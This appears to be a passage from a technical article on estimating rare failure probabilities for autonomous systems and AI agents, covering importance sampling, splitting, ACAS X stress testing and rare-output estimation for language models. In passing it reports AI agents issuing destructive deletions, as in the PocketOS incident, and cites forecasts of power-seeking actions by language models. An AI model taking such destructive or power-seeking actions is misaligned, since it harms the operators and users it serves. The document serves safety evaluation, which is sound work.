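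A hundred copies running at once would finish in three weeks, before anyone had much reason to update the model, but the trials would be less independent. If the same outage affects a hundred customers, a hundred copies of one model may all respond in much the same way, so a hundred recorded successes could amount to little more than one test. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout. Even if every crossing had been flawless, there would have been 7,000 trials of a dark signal but only one of a citywide blackout. For a single trial without failure, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 0.95, so the trial rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, at 95% confidence.

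Copies of one model probably fail together more often than Knight and Leveson's programs did, since those programs had different authors. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure makes another's more likely even if the programmers worked separately. Copies of a model also share everything the model learned. Some randomness in their outputs keeps them from being identical, but updating them all on the same day can give them all the same new weakness.

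The operating distribution also changes, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that stays in one city while the seasons change, and does not assume that autumn and winter driving is fully representative of spring and summer. Agents can also change the distribution. An updated agent that makes more changes to a live system will probably cause different incidents from its predecessor. Extra copies may go to new customers, whose systems break in other ways, or they may work on the same system and interfere with each other, as Waymo's cars did when they blocked one another. A Good–Turing estimate from last year's records would not account for any of these changes.

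### Starting with more than a clean record

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge to reduce the amount of testing, while trying not to overstate what they know. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone could justify. Zhao and colleagues mainly need one number, the probability θ that the system already meets a strict target ε. Their method then uses whichever set of beliefs compatible with that number gives the least confidence after the test.

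With a clean record, the worst case places all the favorable belief exactly at the target and all the doubt at the bound p that the engineer wants to prove. A system at that bound is only just bad enough to matter, so it is the hardest kind of bad system to expose. For 95% confidence, the number of clean trials is then approximately

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with a target of one hundredth of the human death rate. The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million if an engineer is 90% confident in advance that the car meets the target, but rises to 476 million if the engineer is only 10% confident. For an agent with a bound of one failure in 10,000 incidents and a target of one in a million, the same formula gives about 7,500 failure-free trials at 90% prior confidence and 52,000 at 10%.

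The saving is real, but the 90% needs evidence, which might come from the developer's record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n previous products met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight successes out of eight. It would also have to know that each product really had met its target, which would take years of operation if the target were very strict. However long the test, this prior knowledge cannot support a claim stricter than the target.

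The method can also apply evidence from one version of a system to the next, but the new version still needs testing of its own. Suppose that version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99% confident that version B is no worse, B needs to drive about 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. That is more than A needed, because the strong initial confidence applied only to A.

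If test runs may not be independent, a longer clean record can eventually lower confidence that a system is safe. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for the possibility that one failure makes the next more or less likely. In a related model, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that confidence first rises as clean runs accumulate and then falls towards zero. An unsafe system can run without failure for a very long time if conditions stay easy. Past a certain point, more clean runs mostly strengthen the suspicion that the system is unsafe and has only met easy conditions.

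Salako and Muhammad also studied what happens after one failure of a safety monitor, which can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the prior evidence leaves open the possibility that one of these errors is practically impossible, a single error of that kind can destroy the confidence so completely that no number of later successes restores it. Counting failures without recording their type can hide this effect and make a moderate amount of further testing seem sufficient. Operational agents can likewise fail by taking a harmful action or by failing to act, so a log that records only "resolved" and "unresolved" lacks information needed for the calculation.

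Winkler and colleagues object to deliberate pessimism in general. A cautious upper bound can mislead when someone uses it in a later decision, for example to compare an agent with a human engineer whose failure rate is an average with no pessimism added. They would rather be "candid than conservative". Zhao and colleagues accept part of this objection and show that the worst-case beliefs for one question can be too optimistic for another.

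Zhao and colleagues expect strong prior confidence to come partly from simple safety mechanisms that contain no machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. For a cloud agent, one such mechanism is a 48-hour delay on every deletion, like the one Railway introduced after the PocketOS incident. Confidence in the delay is little reason to trust anything else the agent might do. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to achieve it with separate safeguards.

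## Aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars: simulating rare events

A test without failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Engineers with a simulator can get a better estimate because they control how often rare events happen in it. They can make dangerous situations common, observe many failures, and then correct mathematically for the increased frequency. Researchers have used this approach, called rare-event simulation, to test aircraft collision avoidance systems and self-driving car software.

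### Why plain sampling is too slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to run the simulation N times and divide the number of failures by N. The expected number of failures is about Np, and chance typically shifts the count by about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs if p is one in a million. For an error of 1%, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives 10 billion runs.

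At five minutes per simulated incident, 100 million runs would take one test system about 950 years, and nearly all of that time would be spent on runs where nothing went wrong.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw their runs from a distribution in which failures are common and then reweight each run to recover the true probability. Let x stand for everything random in one run, and let p(x) be its probability in real use. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in that run and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

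P = Σ p(x) × I(x).

If q(x) is the probability of the same run in the altered simulation, multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x).

This is now an average over runs of the altered simulation, so testers can estimate it from N such runs:

P ≈ (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

A failure that the testers made a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth of a failure.

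Suppose an agent fails only when a network delay and a disk stall coincide. Each occurs independently in one run in 1,000, so the true failure probability is one in a million. The testers raise the probability of each to one half, and 240 of their 1,000 runs fail. Each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four millionths. The estimate is 240 × 0.000004 / 1,000, which is 0.96 in a million. About 300 runs would have been enough for an error of 10%.

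Now suppose the agent also fails whenever a security certificate expires, which happens in two runs per million. If the testers overlook certificates and leave expirations at their natural frequency, their 1,000 runs will almost certainly include none. They will again estimate a failure probability of about one in a million, with a calculated error of about 5%, when the true probability is about three in a million.

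Importance sampling is still unbiased here, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. In about one repetition in 2,000, a certificate expires during a run that has neither of the other faults. That run has a weight of about 4, which raises the estimate to about 4,000 in a million. This rare overestimate offsets the underestimates in the other repetitions, but a team that performs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

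The calculated error doesn't account for failures that the testers missed, because it depends only on those they observed. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that even an unbiased method can have this problem. The samples all land near the one kind of failure that the testers considered, so the results look as if there were no other. The missed failures can be nearly as likely as the observed ones. In an example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), a system can fail in two ways, one 84% as likely as the other. Testers who aim their sampling at the likelier one will almost certainly miss the other in 1,000 runs, and their estimate of the failure probability will be about 46% too low.

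*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) explains that the ideal sampling distribution contains only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the system's failure probability. But to construct this distribution, testers would already have to know every way the system fails.

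### Splitting

Splitting, also known as subset simulation, requires less knowledge of how the system fails. It does require a measure of how close a run has come to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. Testers run the simulation and keep the tenth of the runs that came closest. They start new runs from copies of those, with fresh random events, keep the closest tenth again, and continue until they reach actual failures. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) writes the result as a product of conditional probabilities. With five intermediate levels, L₁ to L₅, it is

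P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(failure | L₅).

If each of the six factors is one in ten, their product is one in a million, but no step requires testers to observe anything rarer than one in ten.

With n runs per step, the squared relative error in estimating a probability of one in ten is 0.9/(0.1 × n), or 9/n. If the six steps are independent, their squared errors add up to about 54/n. For a total error of 10%, 54/n must equal 0.01, so each step needs 5,400 runs. The six steps together need 32,400 runs instead of 100 million. At five minutes per incident, they would take 112 days on one test system, or little more than a day on a hundred.

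The actual amount of simulation needed is higher, because runs that start from the same copy resemble one another and the steps are not fully independent. A poor measure of closeness to failure is a bigger problem. If some failures come suddenly, from runs that had looked safe, testers will discard most of those runs in the early steps and may never see the failures.

### Searching for near-collisions with ACAS X

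An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, it issues an advisory to the pilot, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a new system, ACAS X, to replace the existing one, TCAS, and an aviation standards body accepted it in 2018. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched prototypes of ACAS X for the most likely ways in which two aircraft could have a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

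Their simulator places two aircraft, both carrying the prototype, on courses that could bring them together. The starting positions come from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar records. The sensors have no noise. Pilots start to follow a first advisory after five seconds and any later one after three, and then comply perfectly. The only random events left, which Lee and colleagues call disturbances, are the maneuvers that pilots choose for themselves. Pilots can turn or change speed at any time, and can climb or descend as they like until they respond to an advisory.

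The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Here the program chooses the disturbances, and it collects three kinds of reward:

- At every step, it gets the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density, so unlikely maneuvers cost more than likely ones.
- If the encounter ends in a near-collision, it gets a large bonus.
- If the encounter ends safely, it gets a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft.

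Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence that ends in a near-collision has the highest total. For example, one maneuver with a probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the total as much as three maneuvers with a probability of 1 in 10 each. Early on, when every attempt ends safely, the distance penalty helps identify which one came closest to a collision.

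The prototype was compiled software with a hidden internal state, so Lee and colleagues could not save an encounter halfway and return to it. Instead, they controlled the seeds that initialize the simulator's random number generator, because the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a branching tree of seed sequences. It mostly extends branches that have produced high rewards, but adds a bonus for branches it has seldom tried.

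With 2,000 attempts per encounter, the search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain sampling found none. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. A pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft, so climbing brought the two closer together. Other cases involved sharp turns, or a pilot who maneuvered strongly against the advisory before complying. Lee and colleagues considered many of these cases extremely unlikely in real flight. ACAS X could prevent some of them by intervening earlier, but would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

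The most useful discovery came from 100 encounters between three aircraft, 25 of which ended in a near-collision. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level and lets them fly around it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, so they all stay level and none moves out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. Like the robotaxis that blocked one another in San Francisco, each aircraft followed a rule that works as long as the others do something different.

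### A likely failure is not a rate

Because the program chose the pilots' maneuvers to cause near-collisions, finding them in 18 of 100 encounters does not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. A longer search would probably have found more. The failure rate is the combined probability of all the slightly different ways a failure can happen, so the probability density of the most likely path does not give the rate either.

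The rates come from separate simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that did not steer the pilots towards a collision. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, ACAS X had a near-collision in 3.6 of every 10,000, compared with 4.4 for TCAS. ACAS X's roughly 27,000 near-collisions were enough to keep the sampling error in its rate below 1%. Plain sampling was practical because these rates are per encounter, not per flight, and are hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

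Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which one system fails and the other does not. They found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. They call the lower count for ACAS X reassuring because it agrees with the sampled rates. The counts are weak evidence by themselves because they depend on how well the search works against each system. The 28 cases are more useful as a list of situations in which the new system does worse than the old one, which an average would not show.

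A search for failures can also supply examples for estimating their probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that importance sampling needs many examples of failures before it can learn where to sample.

### Self-driving cars in hostile traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues set out to estimate the crash rate itself in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They began with a model of ordinary traffic based on recordings of human drivers. Ten times a second, the model assigns probabilities to 33 possible actions for each surrounding car: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking.

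In the accelerated version, almost all cars still drive this way. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car will make a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in. Suppose a human driver would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at that moment, and the network raises it to 1 in 10. A crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. If a run contains several such moments, their weights multiply.

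Training the network was hard because almost every moment of ordinary driving is irrelevant to crashes. The team discarded moments when no maneuver would noticeably change the chance of a crash and trained on the rest. In the basic experiment, a 400-meter drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the data.

For that drive, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in hostile traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Feng and colleagues checked the result by simulating 234 million runs in ordinary traffic, where the car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million. In hostile traffic it crashed about 20,000 times as often, but after reweighting, the two rates agreed, both overall and for each type of crash. This check is good but not very precise, because at that rate 234 million runs contain only about 37 crashes. The benchmark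 itself is therefore uncertain by about 27% either way, and by more for each type of crash.

The claim of a 100,000-fold speed-up has weaker support. It comes from two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones. The estimates took 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one to reach a precision that would need 25 million and 21 million runs in ordinary traffic. Driving that many runs to check was not feasible, so the comparison relies on calculation. The team also used a simplified traffic model on the tracks. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests covered its decisions but not its perception.

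One version of the method underestimated the crash rate because the network learned only from runs it had generated itself. If it never tried a maneuver that often causes a crash, it never learned about that crash, and its training could even steer it away from crashes that were hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that tries a hostile maneuver 1% of the time at critical moments. They could see the error because they had the result from ordinary traffic to compare with. A team that uses importance sampling because it cannot do 200 million runs will not have that comparison.

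### Newer tests with human error

Members of the same group have since added human mistakes to the simulated traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. They then adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the accident statistics.

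Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report 2.93 crashes per million miles among the simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and conclude that the simulation is realistic. But they had adjusted the errors to fit crash statistics, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. Comparing a statistic not used in the adjustment would be a stricter test.

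In the simulation, Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, had an estimated crash rate of one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Plain sampling would have been enough to measure this, since 33,000 simulated miles would contain about 100 crashes. Testing a car as safe as a human driver with the same precision would take 33 million miles, which makes accelerating the simulation worthwhile.

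The test also revealed failures that nobody had listed in advance. For example, the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed the problem after hearing about it. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, presents such discoveries as a main advantage over fixed lists of scenarios, because the traffic reacts to each car and exposes that car's weaknesses.

The method decides which maneuvers are dangerous by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash. This works if the car has trouble in the same situations as people. But if the car fails in a situation that people find easy, the method may not make that situation more common in the tests, and testers could miss the failure, as they missed the expired certificate.

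### What a cloud incident would need

To use these methods on a cloud agent, an operator would need a simulator of the service and a probability for everything random in it: which faults occur, how heavy the load is and when each event happens. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) provides part of this for retry storms, where resent requests keep a server overloaded.

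In the simplest example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. A program that gets no answer within 9 seconds tries again, up to three times. For 200 seconds, the load rises to 20 requests a second. Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one has to wait 9 seconds, so it times out and its sender adds another copy to the queue. In the simulation, the queue was still full ten minutes after the load returned to normal.

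Alvaro and colleagues model this system with two numbers, how many requests are at the server and how many are waiting to be resent, and assign a rate to every possible change in either. After adjusting the rates to fit short simulations, they can calculate how long recovery will take and what effect a remedy would have. Limiting the load to 8 requests a second, for example, clears the queue quickly. A load test of a real service can take a day or more to set up.

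A retry storm suits splitting well because queue length is a natural measure of how close the system is to failure. But the example takes the surge in load as given, so the operator would have to supply the probability of a surge of each size and duration. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), one surge causes only a temporary disruption, while another sets off self-sustaining congestion. The frequency of storms therefore depends on how often surges of the second kind occur, but traffic records contain the fewest examples of the largest surges.

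The probability of a combination of faults is even harder to estimate. If three faults each occur in 1% of hours, independently of one another, all three coincide in one hour in a million. But if a bad software release also causes all three at once in one hour in 100,000, the true figure is 11 in a million. An operator who assumed independence could use importance sampling and get a very precise estimate of one in a million, which would be far too low.

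The operator would also have to connect the agent to the simulator. Lee and colleagues could reproduce any encounter by reusing its random seeds, but a language model's output is partly random, and testers may be unable to control that randomness if another company runs the model. Estimating the model's rarest outputs requires separate methods. The simulator would also need a realistic response to every command the agent might give. To reproduce the PocketOS incident, for example, it would have to let the agent delete storage volumes.

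### Events outside the model

If an event is missing from the model, p(x) is zero for every run that contains it. Plain sampling will never produce such a run, and neither will splitting, which only works with runs the simulator produces. With importance sampling, testers could force the event to happen, but the run's weight would be p(x)/q(x) = 0, so even a catastrophic failure would not change the estimate. More runs would reduce the sampling error, but the estimate would still leave out the event.

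The ACAS X simulator has no pilots who disregard an advisory altogether. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew kept descending on a controller's instruction although TCAS had issued an advisory to climb. The simulator cannot produce that accident, however long the search runs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers other vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather. It also leaves out power cuts, so it could not produce the San Francisco blackout.

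Let u be the share of incidents that fall outside the model. The overall failure rate is then

f = (1 − u) × f_inside + u × f_outside,

and simulation can estimate only f_inside. If engineers built the model from the types of incident in their records, the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough value for u, which was 15% in the earlier example of an operator with 400 incidents. Suppose that the agent fails in one in a million of the incidents inside the model and in one in 100 of those outside it. Its overall failure rate is about 1,500 in a million, and almost all of those failures are invisible in the simulation.

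Operators who do not trust their model can instead count failures in real incidents. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) studies how to do this, partly because the faster methods depend heavily on their assumptions. Counting does not need those assumptions, but it requires the enormous samples that the faster methods were meant to avoid.

Even when testers don't know an event's probability, they can force it and observe what the agent does. The result will not improve the estimate of the failure rate, but it may reveal a weakness they can fix. Waymo, for example, could have tested its remote staff this way without knowing how likely a citywide blackout was.

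## Language models: estimating the frequency of very rare outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different outputs, a few of them extremely rare. If the model controls an agent, one of those rare outputs could be a command that deletes a database.

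Developers usually look for very rare outputs by running the model many times and counting. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model showed no case of the misbehavior being studied. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above about 0.1%. An agent that makes a million decisions a day could misbehave a thousand times a day and still have a 6% chance of passing the same test.

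### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to that query with a given behavior. This probability is tiny for most queries but much higher for a few, and the more queries a model receives, the more likely it is to receive one of those few. A test with a thousand queries will probably miss the worst query in a million.

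Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The highest values often follow a regular pattern even when the rest of the data do not. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Near the top of the range, the score grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

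−ln(−ln pₙ) ≈ a + b × ln n,

where pₙ is the elicitation probability that about one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the highest scores in a small test and then calculate pₙ for a much larger n.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. As n increases tenfold, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. According to the formula, each further tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by 1.5 again. For a million queries, −ln p is 2.7, so p is about 6.5%. Testing a thousand queries would have revealed nothing alarming, but a million queries would probably include one that triggers the behavior about one time in 15.

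Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts could predict undesirable behaviors, such as helping users make dangerous chemicals or taking power-seeking actions, at up to a thousand times the number of queries in the test. Extrapolating that far magnifies any error in the test. In the invented example, if the true probability at the 1-in-1,000 point were half or twice the measured one, the forecast would be 2.6% or 14% instead of 6.5%.

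The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries. This assumption may be reasonable for a chatbot that gains more users of the same kind. But if an operator tests an on-call agent on 1,000 ordinary alarms, the forecast covers the worst of a million ordinary alarms, and the agent's first regional blackout may not resemble any of them.

### Rare inputs

The overall rate of a behavior is an average over all inputs:

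P = Σ D(x) × e(x),

where D(x) is the share of requests that consist of input x, and e(x) is its elicitation probability. Two agents can have the same P for very different reasons. Agent A always deletes the database when it meets one particular incident, which accounts for one incident in a million. Agent B deletes the database in one run out of a million, whatever the incident. Running the agent twice and acting only if both runs agree would stop nearly all of B's deletions and none of A's. A single warning about the dangerous incident might cure A and would do nothing for B.

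*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early attempt to measure failures like A's. Wu and Hilton removed the randomness from the output by always taking the most probable next token, and they varied the input, for example by stringing random English words together. Their models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. For each model and each kind of input, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often each token came out, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested four estimation methods with 65,536 runs each, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

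Two of the methods search for inputs that push the model towards the chosen token, then use importance sampling. The other two extrapolate from the model's ordinary behavior and don't need to find such an input. The more elaborate extrapolation method records the model's internal activity just before it picks a token and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of those would produce the token. This works only if the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee.

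Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still want better ways to extrapolate, because importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the behavior.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to the inputs of larger models. "Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Kim and colleagues took nine school math problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They had each model answer a version several times and used the majority answer, which filters out random errors and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently.

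These mistakes clustered on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when one number was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. To exploit this, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. Their program tries random versions of a problem, records which names and numbers appear in the failures, makes those more common and repeats this ten times. It also keeps drawing some versions from the original mix so that no single result gets an enormous weight.

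For Gemini on the problem with the number 35, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same precision. For other combinations of model and problem, it reduced the number of runs by at most about 17-fold, and in a few cases by almost nothing. The lowest failure rates measured were around 0.01%, ten times the five-nines limit. Where a model made no mistakes in a million trials, Kim and colleagues could only give an upper bound on its failure rate, about five in a million. Still, the measurements distinguish models that look identical on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%, although both would score 99.9% or better.

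An operator usually cannot inspect the internals of a commercial model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small separate model, and 200 random numbers determine which tokens it contains. RareTrap then applies splitting, making each new round of prompts by slightly changing the numbers behind the 10% of prompts that led to the worst responses.

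Eshra and colleagues looked for responses that reach at least 20,000 tokens or repeat endlessly. They tested ten models with public parameters, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts and Claude on about 0.03%. With a limit of 6,000 tokens and a lower reasoning setting, Claude's rate was 0.023%, the lowest they found in a commercial model. That estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of plain samples would have produced about one such response on average.

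The rates depend heavily on where the prompts come from. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano ran on in 54.5% of cases when the prompts came from its own vocabulary, and in 0.93% when they came from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how often users would see the behavior. To get such an estimate, an operator would have to replace the random strings with a realistic distribution of incidents.

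### Iterative Unalignment

To measure a failure like agent B's, testers keep the input fixed and estimate how often the model's own randomness leads to the rare output. Choosing more dangerous inputs is no help here. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model instead, so that the rare output becomes common, and then correct for the alteration. The procedure has five steps:

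1. Testers fix a prompt and define the event by a rule that gives yes or no for any finished output, such as whether it contains the word "Sorceress".
2. They make a copy of the model, have it write 128 outputs, and adjust its parameters (also called weights) so that the chosen word becomes more probable at every step of those outputs.
3. A penalty limits the adjustment. It grows with the difference between the copy's probabilities and the original's, measured over the whole vocabulary at every step.
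4. They repeat this 300 times with fresh outputs. The program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are more even than necessary.
5. They freeze the copy, draw new outputs from it, and reweight those in which the event occurs.

The importance weight of an output with L tokens is a product of L ratios:

w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p_L/q_L),

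where pᵢ is the probability that the original model gives to the i-th token and qᵢ is the probability that the copy gives to it.

The penalty is necessary because making the event common is only half the task. Let r be how often the event occurs in the copy's outputs, and let D measure how uneven the weights of those outputs are, as their variance divided by the square of their mean. With N outputs, the squared relative error of the estimate is

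(1 − r + D) / (r × N).

If the event occurs in half of 100 outputs and all the weights are equal, the error is 10%. If D is 10, the error rises to 46%. A copy without a penalty tends to produce the event in the same easy way over and over, so other ways hardly appear in the sample and the estimate is usually far too low. If the penalty is too strong, the event remains so rare that many samples don't contain it.

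Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The rarest events had a probability of about one in a billion. Most events were the appearance of one particular word in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Jones and colleagues also used keywords, as a sign of harmful information. Words are practical to test because the model computes the word's probability at every step of an ordinary output, even though it almost never writes the word. Adding up these probabilities over many outputs gives the true rate to within about 1%, so Yang and colleagues could check estimates that plain sampling could not have confirmed.

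For 50-token GPT-2 outputs and events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the altered copy needed about 1,100 outputs to estimate the true probability within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including the computation spent on altering the model, the average reduction in computation for these events was still more than 800-fold at every level of precision shown. With 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15 in either direction. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, but not from a one-in-5-million event.

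The method saved much less computation for events that involve several words. When three words had to appear in a given order, the largest saving was 35-fold. It was 11-fold when they could appear in any order, because the copy then has to cover every order. For the most common three-word sequence, which appears in about 3 outputs per 1,000, the method used almost 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. Altering the model takes a fixed amount of computation, so the method uses less than plain sampling only if the event is rare enough.

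Yang and colleagues also sketch how the method might apply to an agent. Suppose the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. It would be hard to adjust a model towards that whole sequence, but testers could make delete commands more common in general. Many of the resulting runs would lack the permissions and so would not count as the event, which wastes effort but doesn't bias the estimate. A target that is too narrow is a worse problem. If testers promoted only one kind of delete command, the copy might hardly ever use the others, and the estimate would probably leave them out. The penalty cannot restore a kind of failure that the target omits, and testers could not detect the gap from the sample, as with the overlooked certificate.

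### Steering, splitting and extrapolation

Other methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shift the model's internal activity by a fixed amount as it writes, in a direction associated with the harmful behavior, and then reweight the outputs. Yang and colleagues put the efficiency gain at 10- to 20-fold for harmful outputs with a probability of around one in 10,000. Finding the direction requires examples of the harmful behavior, which testers lack for very rare events. Yang and colleagues also tried a restricted version of their own method that could only shift the internal activity. It lost more of its advantage as they required greater precision, which suggests that a simple shift is too crude to make all the forms of an event common in the right proportions.

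In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from finished texts and change them bit by bit in a random search that favors texts closer to the event. Yang and colleagues gave this search 38% more computation than their own method. It worked well for moderately rare events but never found one rarer than about one in 100,000.

Splitting also works on text. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the original model write many outputs in parallel, pausing at regular intervals. At each pause, the program sorts the unfinished outputs into groups, copies outputs in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts the outputs' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but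 it is precise only if the groups separate beginnings likely to lead to the rare behavior from the rest. Liu and colleagues group early fragments by the model's internal activity and later ones by a score for the behavior.

In the main test, a small model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient, because it is hard to predict from a story's first words how it will end. Over 40 repetitions, the best average estimate was within 1% of the reference value, but single estimates varied by more than the probability itself. The reference value is also uncertain by almost 30%, because it came from about a million plain samples, only 13 of which were toxic.

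Liu and colleagues ran Angell's method on the same stories. Its estimates varied so much that it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling by their formula, whereas Yang and colleagues mention a 10- to 20-fold saving. The task was different, and Liu and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so this is weak evidence against Angell's. It does show that a saving measured on one kind of event may not carry over to another.

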